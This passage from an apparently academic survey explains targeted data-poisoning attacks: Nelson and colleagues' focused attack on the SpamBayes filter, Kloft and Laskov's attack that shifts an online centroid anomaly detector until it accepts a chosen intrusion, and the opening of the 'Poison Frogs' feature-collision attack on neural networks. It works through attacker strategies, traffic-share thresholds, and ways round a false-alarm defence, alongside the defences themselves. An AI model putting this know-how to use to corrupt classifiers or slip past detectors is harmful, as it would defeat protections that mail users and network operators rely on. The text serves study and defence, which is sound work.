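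Their objective is overall error, which normally gives little information about a single item. This theorem does limit what can happen to a single target, because it measures error as the expected squared distance $R$ between the learned weights and the true ones. Suppose the label is the sign of the score, and the true weights give $x^*$ the score $s$. To flip the label, the attacker must move the weights by at least $|s|/\|x^*\|$, where $\|x^*\|$ is the length of $x^*$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a flip is then at most $R\,\|x^*\|^2/s^2$. For the target in the worked example, with $s=0.8$ and $\|x^*\|^2=2$, that is about $3.1\,R$, so an $R$ of 0.01 leaves a risk of at most about 3%. As the stream grows and the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed, this risk goes to zero for every item with a nonzero true score, though it takes longest for items close to the boundary. The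 negative result doesn't carry over to single targets, because weights that fail to converge may still classify a particular target correctly.

Hu and Duan also tested image classifiers on 100 tasks, ten of which they poisoned with shifted attacks. On one of the two datasets, test accuracy gave no clear sign of the attack, but the scores from their check on consecutive updates rose sharply at the poisoned tasks. A learner that stored clean examples from earlier tasks and trained on them again alongside the new data withstood the attack better than one that used only a standard penalty. The stored examples pull the weights back after each poisoned update, as the honest email did in the worked example.

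## Blocking one legitimate email by training the spam filter

SpamBayes, the filter in the bidding firm's attack, learns more simply than the gradient-trained models above. It counts how many spam emails and how many legitimate ones contain each word, and an attacker can raise the spam counts by sending email. The counting is simple enough to trace an attack on one message by hand, from the injected emails to the label on the target.

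Nelson and colleagues call this the focused attack. It works only if the victim trains the filter on emails the attacker has sent, which they call the contamination assumption. This happens automatically if the victim retrains on all incoming mail. A victim who retrains only on the filter's mistakes is harder to attack, though the attacker may be able to write emails that the current filter misclassifies. As before, the filter trains on the attack emails as spam, and the attacker cannot choose their headers, the lines that record the sender and the route. SpamBayes also learns from headers, so a bid from an address the customer already knows should keep some evidence in its favour.

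### The score of a single word

SpamBayes breaks each email into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and header lines. It records whether a token occurs in an email and ignores how often. Let $N_S$ be the number of spam emails in the training set and $N_H$ the number of legitimate ones, which the spam literature calls ham. If $N_S(w)$ spam emails and $N_H(w)$ ham emails contain the token $w$, its raw spam score is

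$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

This score compares the fraction of spam that contains the token with the fraction of ham that does. A token scores 0.5 if it is equally common in both, 1 if it occurs only in spam, and 0 if it occurs only in ham.

A word that has turned up once, in a single spam email, would also score 1, which is far too confident. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a prior value $x$:

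$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s+N(w)}$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training emails that contain the token, and $s$ is the strength of the prior. By default $s=1$ and $x=0.5$, so the prior counts as much as one email.

Take a filter trained on 2,500 ham and 2,500 spam emails, and a word that has appeared in 20 of the ham emails and in no spam. Its raw score is 0 and its smoothed score is $0.5/21$, or about 0.02. The attacker now sends 100 emails containing the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The raw score becomes

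$$\frac{100/2600}{100/2600+20/2500}\approx 0.828$$

and the smoothed score about 0.83. A word that was strong evidence of legitimate email is now fairly strong evidence of spam.

The same 100 emails have very different effects on words with other histories:

| The word in the original 5,000 emails | In the attack emails? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | Yes | 0.500 | 0.995 |
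| In 1 ham, no spam | Yes | 0.250 | 0.985 |
| In 20 ham, no spam | Yes | 0.024 | 0.825 |
| In 1,000 ham, 500 spam | Yes | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| In 20 ham, 20 spam | No | 0.500 | 0.490 |

The scores of common words hardly change, while those of rare words rise almost to 1. The last row shows that the score of a word left out of the attack emails falls slightly as a side effect, because these emails increase the total amount of spam and the word now occurs in a smaller fraction of it.

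If the mailbox holds about as much ham as spam, and the word has appeared in $h$ ham emails and no spam, then $k$ attack emails raise its raw score to roughly $k/(k+h)$. This score depends on how many legitimate emails contain the word, not on the size of the mailbox. Attack budgets are usually stated as the attacker's share of the training data, which can therefore be a poor guide to the danger. For example, ten emails are enough to give a high spam score to the name of a firm that the customer has heard from once, whether the mailbox holds a thousand emails or a million.

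### From word scores to a label

SpamBayes classifies an email using at most 150 of the email's tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling independent pieces of evidence, to calculate how well the tokens together fit spam and, separately, how well they fit ham. The message score is the average of the spam result and one minus the ham result, so it runs from 0 to 1. By default, the filter labels a message ham if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

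Suppose the target has ten informative words, each with the history of the word in the example, and the attacker puts some of them into 100 attack emails. The formulas give:

| Target words in the attack emails | Message score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.00 | Ham |
| 4 of 10 | 0.09 | Ham |
| 5 of 10 | 0.20 | Unsure |
| 8 of 10 | 0.74 | Unsure |
| 9 of 10 | 0.95 | Spam |
| 10 of 10 | 0.99 | Spam |

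Half of the words are enough to make the filter unsure, but the attacker needs nine of them to get the message labeled as spam. Some mail programs move unsure messages into a separate folder, which users may check from time to time. Others leave them in the inbox, where the customer sees the rival's bid and the attack fails.

### Choosing the words

Nelson and colleagues represent the attacker's knowledge as the probability, for each word, that it will appear in the next legitimate email. The attacker wants to write the attack email that most raises the expected score of that message. They observe that adding a word to the attack email does not change the score of any other word, so the attacker can consider each word separately. They also argue that the message score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. Adding a word can therefore only help, and an attacker who knows the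 target exactly should include every word of it.

By the same reasoning, an attacker who knows nothing about the target would include every possible word. This is called the dictionary attack, and it is aimed at legitimate email in general. The focused attack can use messages of ordinary length because it only has to affect one email. Its messages can also include other words to disguise their purpose, since these do not weaken the effect on the target's words.

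The second observation turned out to be slightly wrong. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), traces the problem to the band between 0.4 and 0.6, where the filter ignores words. For example, a message with one informative word at 0.98 and a second word at 0.55 scores 0.98. If the attack raises the second word to 0.61, the filter starts to count it, and the message score drops to 0.93 because this word is much weaker evidence of spam than the first. The exception disappears for messages with more than 150 words outside the band.

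Nelson also found that SpamBayes computes word scores as if ham and spam were equally common. If spam outnumbers ham by more than about seven to one, including a word in an attack email can give that word a lower score than leaving it out would. He concludes that including all the target's words is optimal only for a simplified version of the problem. Finding the best set would require searching combinations of words, which he thinks no real attacker could do, and the simple attack works well enough without that search.

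### How much of the target the attacker must know

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails based on mail from the energy company Enron. Each run began with a clean inbox of 5,000 emails, half of them spam. They picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and ran the experiment five times with fresh samples. Every attack email carried the complete header of a randomly chosen spam email, to respect the limit on what the attacker controls. They simulated partial knowledge of the target by letting the attacker correctly guess each of its words with a fixed probability.

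With 300 attack emails and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the classification changed for 60% of the targets. This figure evidently includes targets labelled unsure, because the targets were legitimate emails and the paper reports how many were labelled ham, unsure and spam after the attack. With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time, but it is unclear whether this also includes unsure. Nelson and colleagues plot one curve for targets labelled spam and another for targets labelled spam or unsure, and do not state which one the 32% comes from.

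The reported size of the larger attack also contains a mistake. They describe the 300 emails as 16% of the 5,000 original training emails, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, and 16% would be 800. Their list of settings does not resolve this, because it increases the attack in steps of two percentage points and so includes both 6% and 16%. A one-digit error seems the most likely explanation. But the 60% result may have taken 800 emails, so it would be unwise to quote either number as certain.

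Two later accounts leave the 16% out and report new experiments. Barreno and colleagues used inboxes of about 1,000 emails, half of them spam, and attacks that made up 1% of the training data, which is only about ten emails. They averaged over 35 attacks:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
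| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

Without an attack, the same filter labelled 97% of legitimate emails ham, 2.5% unsure and almost none spam, so the attack accounts for nearly all of these errors. The rule $k/(k+h)$ helps explain how only ten attack emails can have this effect. In an inbox this small, they raise a word's score above 0.6 if it had appeared in no spam and at most six ham emails, and most of the distinctive words in a given message are probably that rare.

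In the table, an attacker who guesses 30% of the words changes the label of 70% of the targets, but almost all of these are labelled unsure. To get most targets labelled spam, the attacker must know far more than half of the words. A firm might know that many if its competitors all answer the same tender on the same form. If it knows only the rival's name and product line, it probably could not block the rival's email unless the customer's mail program hides unsure messages.

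In his thesis, Nelson reports a stronger attack in inboxes of 10,000 emails. When the attacker used 101 attack emails and knew half of the target's words, the filter labelled the target spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. This seems inconsistent with the 32% from 2008, when a similar number of attack emails went into an inbox half the size. For the new experiment, Nelson had the attacker know exactly half of the words in each target, rather than a share that varied between targets, and used only targets with more than 100 tokens. He considers the new results more accurate. The definition of an error may also explain part of the gap. If the 32% counts only spam labels, it is fairly close to the 23% in the table, and most of the apparent conflict disappears.

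The results of these experiments don't include the filter's accuracy on other legitimate emails after a focused attack, so they don't show how well the attack preserves overall accuracy. A defence that rejects training emails when they lower accuracy missed most of the attack emails, which is indirect evidence that the damage was small.

### The attack and the retraining schedule

These experiments tested a single target, but they only approximated online learning. Nelson and colleagues envisaged weekly retraining, but in each run they trained the filter on one contaminated inbox and classified the target immediately afterward. This difference matters less for SpamBayes than it would for the learners in the previous section because, as Nelson points out, SpamBayes learns the same model whether it trains on all its emails at once or one at a time, in any order. The injected emails therefore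 have the same effect wherever they appear in the stream, provided that they arrive before the last retraining and that the filter keeps its old counts.

The experiments leave out the mail that arrives between the attack and the target, but the formulas give a rough idea of its effect. Suppose that after the 100 attack emails the customer receives another 5,000 messages with the same mix as before, and the word from the first example again appears in 20 ham emails and no spam. Its score falls from 0.83 to 0.71. After 45,000 such messages the score is down to 0.33, and the filter again treats the word as evidence of legitimate mail. But if the word is the rival's name and appears in none of the later mail, its score stays at about 0.98 or 0.99, where the attack left it. Poisoning tied to rare words therefore lasts longest in this counting filter too, which matches the inference from the gradient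 formula.

Nelson also tested an attack meant to get spam delivered. The attack emails had harmless text under a spammer's usual header, and he assumed that users would mistake them for legitimate mail, so they entered training as ham. Once they made up about 1% of the training set, the filter labelled more than 80% of the spammer's real advertisements ham or unsure, up from about 10%. The attack helps every message with that header, so it targets a sender rather than a single email.

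### Attempts against filters in use

SpamBayes had been downloaded over 700,000 times by 2008, and other filters use the same learning method. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a chapter on the attack in the textbook *Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists the filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird, the learning component of SpamAssassin, and BogoFilter. The damage from the attack would depend on how each product uses the learned score. SpamAssassin, for example, combines it with hand-written rules, which an attacker cannot retrain.

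The evidence that anyone has used such attacks is weaker than the evidence that they work. When the 2008 study appeared, Mason (2008) responded with *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. He compared the study to a 2004 technical report and said he had not seen spammers use these attacks in the four years since. Two years later, Nelson reproduced four emails that his colleagues had received between 2006 and 2010. They advertise nothing and consist of strings of unrelated words, many of them rare, such as "asphyxiate", "bladderwort" and "crankcase". He thinks they may well have been attempts to poison a filter, but adds that nobody had observed them in the numbers needed to affect a large commercial service. They could also be spam that lost its advertisement in transit. Either way, the random words look more like a dictionary attack than an attempt to block a particular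 message.

The clearest account of real attempts comes from Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team. In *Attacks against machine learning*, he says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the bidding firm in the focused attack, whose emails carry correct labels, these spammers falsified labels, and they wanted to get spam delivered in bulk rather than block one email. Bursztein does not report whether any of the attempts succeeded. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who shifts one classifier may not change the final decision.

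Bursztein also describes what he calls feedback weaponization, in which people abuse a feedback system so that it penalises legitimate content, such as a competitor's. The motive is much closer to the bidding firm's. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein also shows a post from a black-market forum about using Google to take out a competitor. The CNN campaign had a single target, but ratings feed directly into an app's ranking, so the attackers lowered the app's score and didn't need to retrain a classifier to misjudge it.

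The antivirus company Kaspersky, writing on its research site Securelist, considers data poisoning in general far more dangerous to one of its anti-spam models than specially crafted inputs, because outsiders cannot interact with the model directly. Kaspersky was assessing a risk and did not report an actual attack.

None of these cases is a documented attempt to train a filter to block one chosen message. Those with known dates are from 2006 to 2018, so they are a weak guide to the filters of 2026. A successful focused attack would also probably go undetected. Its emails look like ordinary spam, the filter still works for other mail, and a customer who never sees a bid has little reason to search for it. The rival who sent it might ask why there was no reply, but would more likely conclude that the bid had lost.

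## Moving an anomaly detector until it accepts a chosen intrusion

An anomaly detector on a computer network can flag an attack that nobody has seen before, but it has to keep learning because normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software people use. An attacker can therefore send data that the detector accepts as normal, making each item slightly more like a planned intrusion, until the detector accepts the intrusion too.

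Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much data an attacker must inject to make a very simple detector accept a chosen intrusion. The detector learns online, updating after every example it accepts. The attacker can only add data and chooses a single intrusion in advance. Nelson and Joseph had analysed the same detector in 2006, assuming that it never discards data. Kloft and Laskov also credit a version of that analysis to Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). The 2012 paper adds detectors that discard data, legitimate traffic that arrives during the attack, and a defence.

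### The detector and the attack point

The detector represents each item as a vector and computes the centroid $c$, the mean of its training points. It accepts a new item $x$ as normal if $\|x-c\|\le r$ and flags it otherwise, so the accepted region is a ball of radius $r$ around $c$. Several intrusion detection systems have used versions of this method because it is fast. A kernel function lets the same calculation describe regions with more complicated shapes.

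The detector never trains on items it flags, but it trains on every item it accepts, which moves the centre. The radius stays fixed because in practice an operator sets it by hand after looking at false alarms. Kloft and Laskov note that a detector that learned its own radius would give the attacker a second thing to poison. They also assume the detector starts from clean data.

The target is an attack point $A$ outside the ball. Let $c_0$ be the centre before the attack and $a$ the vector of length 1 that points from $c_0$ towards $A$. After $i$ updates the centre is $c_i$, and the displacement

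$$D_i=\frac{(c_i-c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

measures how far it has moved towards $A$, in radii. If the centre moves straight towards $A$, the detector accepts $A$ once the displacement equals the original gap between $A$ and the edge of the ball. An attack point 1.18 radii from the centre, for example, requires a displacement of 0.18.

The detector's only adjustable parameter is its centre, so the attack cannot change the prediction for $A$ alone. As the ball moves, the detector also starts to accept other intrusions near $A$ and to flag legitimate data on the opposite side.

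### The best place for an injected point

Suppose the detector adds a point $x$ to an average over $m$ points. The new centre is $c+\frac{1}{m}(x-c)$, so the displacement grows by

$$\frac{(x-c)\cdot a}{m\,r}$$

Because $a$ has length 1, the inner product $(x-c)\cdot a$ is at most $\|x-c\|$, and the detector trains on $x$ only if $\|x-c\|\le r$. The displacement therefore grows by at most $1/m$. It grows by exactly that much only when

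$$x=c+r\,a$$

which is the point on the edge of the ball in the direction of $A$. Any point closer to the centre, or off to one side, wastes part of the step.

The largest possible step, $1/m$, is the same wherever the centre is, so the attacker cannot gain by taking a smaller step now to get larger ones later. The greedy strategy of taking the best step each time is therefore also the best plan for the whole attack. By contrast, the greedy attacker did badly in the cluster-tracking test by Zhang and colleagues.

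In one dimension, let the centre be 0, the radius 1 and the attack point $A$ 1.18, with $m$ fixed at $1{,}000$. The attacker injects a point at 1, which moves the centre to 0.001. The edge of the ball is now at 1.001, so the attacker injects the next point there. After 180 injections the edge is at 1.18 and the detector accepts $A$. None of the injected points raised an alarm, because the detector accepted each of them too.

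### Keeping all data or only a window

If the detector starts with $n$ clean points and never discards any, the $k$-th injected point is one of $n+k$ and moves the centre by $1/(n+k)$ radii. After $i$ injections the displacement is

$$D_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\;\le\;\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because each term $1/(n+k)$ is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n+k-1$ and $n+k$, and these areas add up to the logarithm. Solving for $i$ shows that the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ injected points to reach a displacement $D$. Nelson and Joseph's encouraging result was that this number grows exponentially with the distance to the target.

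However, a detector that never forgets adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic. Kloft and Laskov therefore study detectors that use a fixed number of points, $n$, and remove one whenever they add one. The simplest version is the average-out rule, which removes a point equal to the current mean. The detector only has to store the centre, and the weight of each old point shrinks by a factor of $1-1/n$ with every new one. Each injection now moves the centre by $1/n$, however many came before, so

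$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

For $n=1{,}000$ and a displacement of 3, the attacker needs about 19,100 injections if the detector keeps every point, but only 3,000 under the average-out rule. For a displacement of 0.18, the attacker needs about 197 injections if the detector keeps every point and 180 under the average-out rule. Exponential and linear growth therefore differ greatly only for targets far outside the ball. None of the real intrusions that Kloft and Laskov tested needed a displacement above 0.18.

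A detector that keeps all its data has another advantage, since its $n$ grows with honest traffic. Once it has seen 100,000 honest points, a displacement of 0.18 takes about 19,700 injections. With a window of 1,000, the same displacement takes 180 injections, however long the detector has been running.

Forgetting also helps the detector recover. If the attacker stops and only honest points centred on $c_0$ arrive, the average-out detector loses half of its displacement after about 693 of them. The detector that kept everything now holds 1,197 points and needs another 1,197 honest ones to do the same.

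### Other ways of removing old points

If the detector removes a point $x_{\text{old}}$ when the attacker injects $x$, the displacement increases by $(x-x_{\text{old}})\cdot a/(n\,r)$. This increase depends on which point is removed, so a different removal rule might make the attack harder.

Random-out removes a point at random. On average that point equals the current mean, so the expected displacement after $i$ injections is again $i/n$.

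Oldest-out removes the oldest point in the window, like an ordinary sliding window. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule much like average-out, because the attacker knows in advance which point will leave. A direct calculation suggests that it is a somewhat weaker defence. For the first $n$ injections, the departing points are honest and centred on $c_0$, while each injected point lies one radius beyond the current centre. The average step is then $(1+D_i)/n$, which grows as the attack proceeds. With a window of 1,000, the attacker reaches a displacement of 0.18 after about 166 injections and a displacement of 3 after about 1,670, compared with 180 and 3,000 under average-out.

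Nearest-out looks more promising because it removes the existing point closest to the new one, which keeps the window diverse. An attacker who keeps injecting at the same spot on the edge mostly replaces their own earlier points and gains little. The attacker therefore chooses which point to push out. Each point in the window has a Voronoi cell, the region where it is the nearest neighbour. The attacker finds the best position in the part of each cell that lies inside the ball, compares the gains, and injects the best candidate. A point can become a permanent obstacle if its cell stops overlapping the moving ball, because nothing the detector accepts can then remove it. The attacker has to replace such a point before this happens.

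Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for nearest-out, so they simulated it with a window of 100 points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. The displacement again grew linearly over 500 injections. The attack made about as much progress in few dimensions as it did against a detector that keeps every point. In many dimensions, it made even more progress than it did against average-out.

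They explain this with a rough argument about volume. If $n$ equal cells fill a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, each has a radius of about $n^{-1/d}\,r$. For $n=100$, that is a tenth of the ball's radius in 2 dimensions and about 95% of it in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, an injected point can therefore land far from the point it replaces, even though that point is its nearest neighbour. Network data usually have many dimensions, so nearest-out offers little protection for intrusion detection.

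### When honest traffic keeps arriving

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. A detector on a real network also receives honest traffic, which pulls the centre back. In Kloft and Laskov's model of this, each new point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and from honest users otherwise. They use the average-out rule, and assume that honest points average to $c_0$ and that the detector accepts all of them.

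An injected point increases the displacement by $1/n$, and an honest point reduces it by $D_i/n$ on average. The expected displacement therefore changes according to

$$E(D_{i+1})=E(D_i)+\frac{1}{n}\Big(\nu-(1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\Big)$$

where $i$ now counts all arrivals, honest and injected. The further the centre has moved, the harder each honest point pulls it back. The two forces balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)E(D_i)$. Starting from zero, the expected displacement is

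$$E(D_i)=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\Big)^{i}\right)$$

and it never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$, however long the attack lasts. To reach an expected displacement of $D$, the attacker needs a share of more than $D/(1+D)$. For $D=0.18$ that is about 15.3%.

With $n=1{,}000$ the formula gives:

| Attacker's share of arrivals | Highest expected displacement | Arrivals until it reaches 0.18 | Injected points among them |
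|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | Never | – |
| 10% | 0.111 | Never | – |
| 16% | 0.190 | about 3,450 | about 550 |
| 20% | 0.250 | about 1,590 | about 320 |
| 50% | 1.000 | about 400 | about 200 |
| 100% | No limit | 180 | 180 |

The attack is slow when the attacker's share is just above the critical share, and it uses three times as many injected points as it would without honest traffic. Injecting more points does not help if the share is just below the critical one.

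Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for a detector that keeps all its data. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exponential bound assumes that the attacker supplies every point. If the detector that keeps all its data also receives honest points, the same balance gives the same limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. The limit comes from the honest traffic, and the window size affects only how fast the centre approaches it. When the attacker supplies 20% of the points, the centre takes about 3,900 arrivals to reach 0.18 if the detector keeps all its data, compared with 1,590 if its window is limited.

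### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The share bound assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, but some fall outside the ball as it moves. The detector flags these points and no longer trains on them, so they stop pulling the centre back. The attacker then supplies a larger share of the data the detector learns from, which speeds up the attack.

The same effect gives the defender a warning. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false-positive rate, the share of honest points that the detector flags. If it rises above a cap $\alpha$, the operator stops online updates and restores an earlier, safe state. As long as the rate stays below the cap, the detector can lose only a small part of the honest pull, and they prove that

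$$E(D_i)\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

The proof also assumes that honest data are spread symmetrically around $c_0$ along the attack direction. When $\alpha=0$, the bound is the same as the earlier one, which keeps the expected displacement under 0.18 as long as the attacker's share of the data is below 15.3%. A cap of 0.5% lowers this threshold to 14.8%, and a cap of 2.5% to 13.1%, so a modest cap preserves most of the guarantee.

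The formal statement of this rule seems to contain a misprint. In a preprint with the same title, Kloft and Laskov (2010) write that the detector updates normally if it accepts at most a share $1-\alpha$ of honest points and resets otherwise. Taken literally, this rule would make the detector keep learning when false alarms were frequent and reset when they were rare. The 2012 journal version prints the same inequality. But the surrounding text describes the opposite rule, and the proof sets the displacement to zero when the rejection rate exceeds $\alpha$, so the error does not affect the bound. The journal version also states that the attack fails if the attack point is closer than $\nu/(1-\nu)$. It should say that the attack fails if the gap between the attack point and the ball is larger than that.

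A rise in false alarms is a reliable warning only if enough honest data lie near the edge of the ball. Suppose that all honest points lie within 0.8 radii of the original centre. Moving the centre 0.18 radii straight towards the target makes the detector accept the intrusion, but all honest points are still within 0.98 radii of the new centre, so the detector never flags an honest request during the attack. The cap limits how much the attacker can gain from excluding honest data, but it does not ensure that anyone notices the attack.

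The operator also needs to know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence. If the estimate simply counts alarms, an attacker could send harmless but unusual requests to push it above the cap and stop the detector from learning. Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that deliberately cause false alarms but do not analyze them.

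### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute in Berlin. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew 2,950 at random to serve as normal data. For intrusions, they used Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, to generate 69 attacks from 20 classes of exploit (input that makes a vulnerable program run harmful code). They adjusted the attacks so that only the malicious content would distinguish them from normal requests.

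The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, scaled to remove the effect of the request's length. Without poisoning, it scored 0.987 on a measure of detection at false-positive rates below 1%, where a perfect detector scores 1. There are $256^3$ (nearly 17 million) possible three-byte sequences, but about 250 dimensions captured 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests. Even 250 dimensions are enough to make nearest-out vulnerable.

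In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all new data. The detector used a window of 250 requests and the nearest-out rule, and Kloft and Laskov set its radius so that it flagged 0.1% of the training data. They chose one instance from each of the 20 classes and continued each attack until the detector accepted the chosen instance. Every attack succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the window, or about 88 requests. The journal version gives the minimum as 2%, and the preprint gives it as 0.

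The displacement grew linearly, as in the simulations, but only about half as fast as the theory predicts for average-out. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower growth to the approximations an attacker has to make with real data. In the theory, the attacker can inject a point anywhere in the ball, but a real attacker has to send a sequence of bytes, and finding the best sequence for a given point is computationally hard. Kloft and Laskov built their injected requests from pieces of ordinary ones, which can make the requests very long and therefore conspicuous.

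For an attacker with a limited share of the traffic, they measured how far each exploit class lay outside the ball around 1,000 normal requests and calculated the critical share from $D/(1+D)$. These are some of the results:

| Exploit class | Distance from the ball, in radii | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
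| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

The first and last rows are the extremes among the 20 classes. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a shorter conference paper, accordingly gives the share of traffic an attacker needs as 5% to 15%. The preprint and the journal article give 5% to 20%, but none of the listed values is close to 20%.

Kloft and Laskov checked these predicted shares at both ends of the range by simulating the attack on an average-out detector, and the formula was accurate in both cases. The attack for the WebDAV exploit was predicted to need 15.2% of the traffic, and it failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. The attack for the WebAdmin exploit was predicted to need 5.5%, and it failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

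There is less evidence for the false-alarm defence. Kloft and Laskov ran the WebDAV attack for 10,000 steps with various shares of the traffic and recorded the highest false-positive rate on separate honest requests. They concluded that 0.5% was a reasonable cap, because a lower one would suspend learning almost permanently and a much higher one would let an attack pass unnoticed. But they report no run in which the cap stopped an attack. Their test of this defence included the attack with 16% of the traffic, which succeeded.

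### How far the guarantee extends

Several assumptions favour the attacker, which makes the guarantee more conservative. The attacker is assumed to know the algorithm and the centre's exact position at all times. Kloft and Laskov justify this by arguing that someone who can observe traffic to the same server can train a similar detector. An attacker with a less accurate estimate of the centre would aim in slightly the wrong direction and need more data. The analysis also allows attack points that no real request could produce.

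Other assumptions favour the defender. The bound applies to the expected displacement, and the actual displacement fluctuates around it. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance, which shrinks as the window grows. For a window of 1,000 and a share of 14%, the long-run standard deviation is at most about 0.026 radii by their bound and at least 0.01 by a direct calculation from their model. The expected displacement levels off at 0.163, so the 0.18 that the WebDAV exploit requires is less than two standard deviations away. An attacker who can track the centre could wait until a fluctuation moves it far enough, then send the exploit. This did not happen in the simulation at 14%, which lasted about ten window lengths, but it could happen in a longer attack. With a window of 100,000, the standard deviation would be ten times smaller, and a large enough fluctuation would be very unlikely.

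The share $\nu$ also has to hold throughout the stream, not just on average. If a site receives 10,000 honest requests a day and uses a window of 1,000, an attacker who sends 180 requests contributes only 1.8% of the day's traffic. But if those 180 arrive with hardly any honest requests in between, they move the centre by 0.18 radii, and the attacker can send the exploit immediately afterwards. The relevant share is therefore the highest one the attacker can reach over a stretch of traffic comparable to the window, perhaps at night when few honest users are active. With a larger window, the same shift takes more requests, such as 1,800 for $n=10{,}000$.

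The most troublesome assumption is that honest data always average to $c_0$. If that were true, the detector would have no need to learn online, and the operator could simply freeze it after the initial training. Suppose instead that the honest average drifts by $\delta$ radii towards the attack point. The balance then shifts to

$$E(D)=\delta+\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

For a displacement of 0.18, a drift of 0.1 lowers the critical share from 15.3% to about 7.4%, and an equal drift in the opposite direction raises it to about 21.9%. An attacker who can choose when to strike would wait for a favourable drift, which might not take long because web traffic changes with the time of day.

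Drift also undermines the false-alarm defence. It moves honest data towards the edge of the ball before the centre catches up, so false alarms can rise without an attack. Restoring the earlier state then makes things worse, because the old centre fits the current traffic even less well. Hu and Duan's negative result on continual learning stems from the same difficulty.

The web experiments could not test any of this because the average of the honest requests did not drift. The requests came from ten days of traffic, but the simulations of the limited attacker drew them repeatedly from a fixed random sample of 500. Kloft and Laskov end by calling for similar analyses of more complex learning algorithms. Other researchers have since applied the model to face recognition systems that update their stored record of a user, but the bounds above still depend on the centre being the only part of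 the detector that changes.

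## Poisoning neural networks with correctly labelled examples

Unlike an anomaly detector that learns what is normal, most classifiers need labelled training data, and someone other than the attacker usually assigns the labels, as in the spam case. An attacker who could choose them could add a copy of the target with the wrong label, and a network that fits its training data closely would repeat the error. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) instead considers an attacker who leaves pictures on the web for a data-collecting program to pick up, and who must expect each one to be labelled correctly.

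A correctly labelled image can poison a neural network because networks and people classify images differently. The early layers of an image classifier turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that uses only the features. A change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice can change the features a lot. A picture can therefore look like a dog, and be correctly labelled "dog", while its features match those of a particular picture of a fish. Training on the dog picture makes the last layer more likely to classify images with similar features as "dog".

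### Colliding with the target

Shafahi and colleagues call their method feature collision. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$, $x^*$ the target, and $b$ a base image from the class the attacker wants the target to end up in. The poisoned image is

$$p=\arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term moves the poison image's features towards the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to the base image's, so that a person still gives it the base label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker needs the network's weights but not its training data. An attacker could plausibly have the weights when the owner has started from a public network, as many do.

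The first test used transfer learning, in which the owner takes a trained network, freezes its feature layers and trains only a new last layer. Shafahi and colleagues used InceptionV3 to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. For each of 1,099 target images from the test set, they added one poisoned image to the training set, trained the last layer from random weights, and checked how the network labelled the target. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

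They point out that the task made the attack easier. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one.

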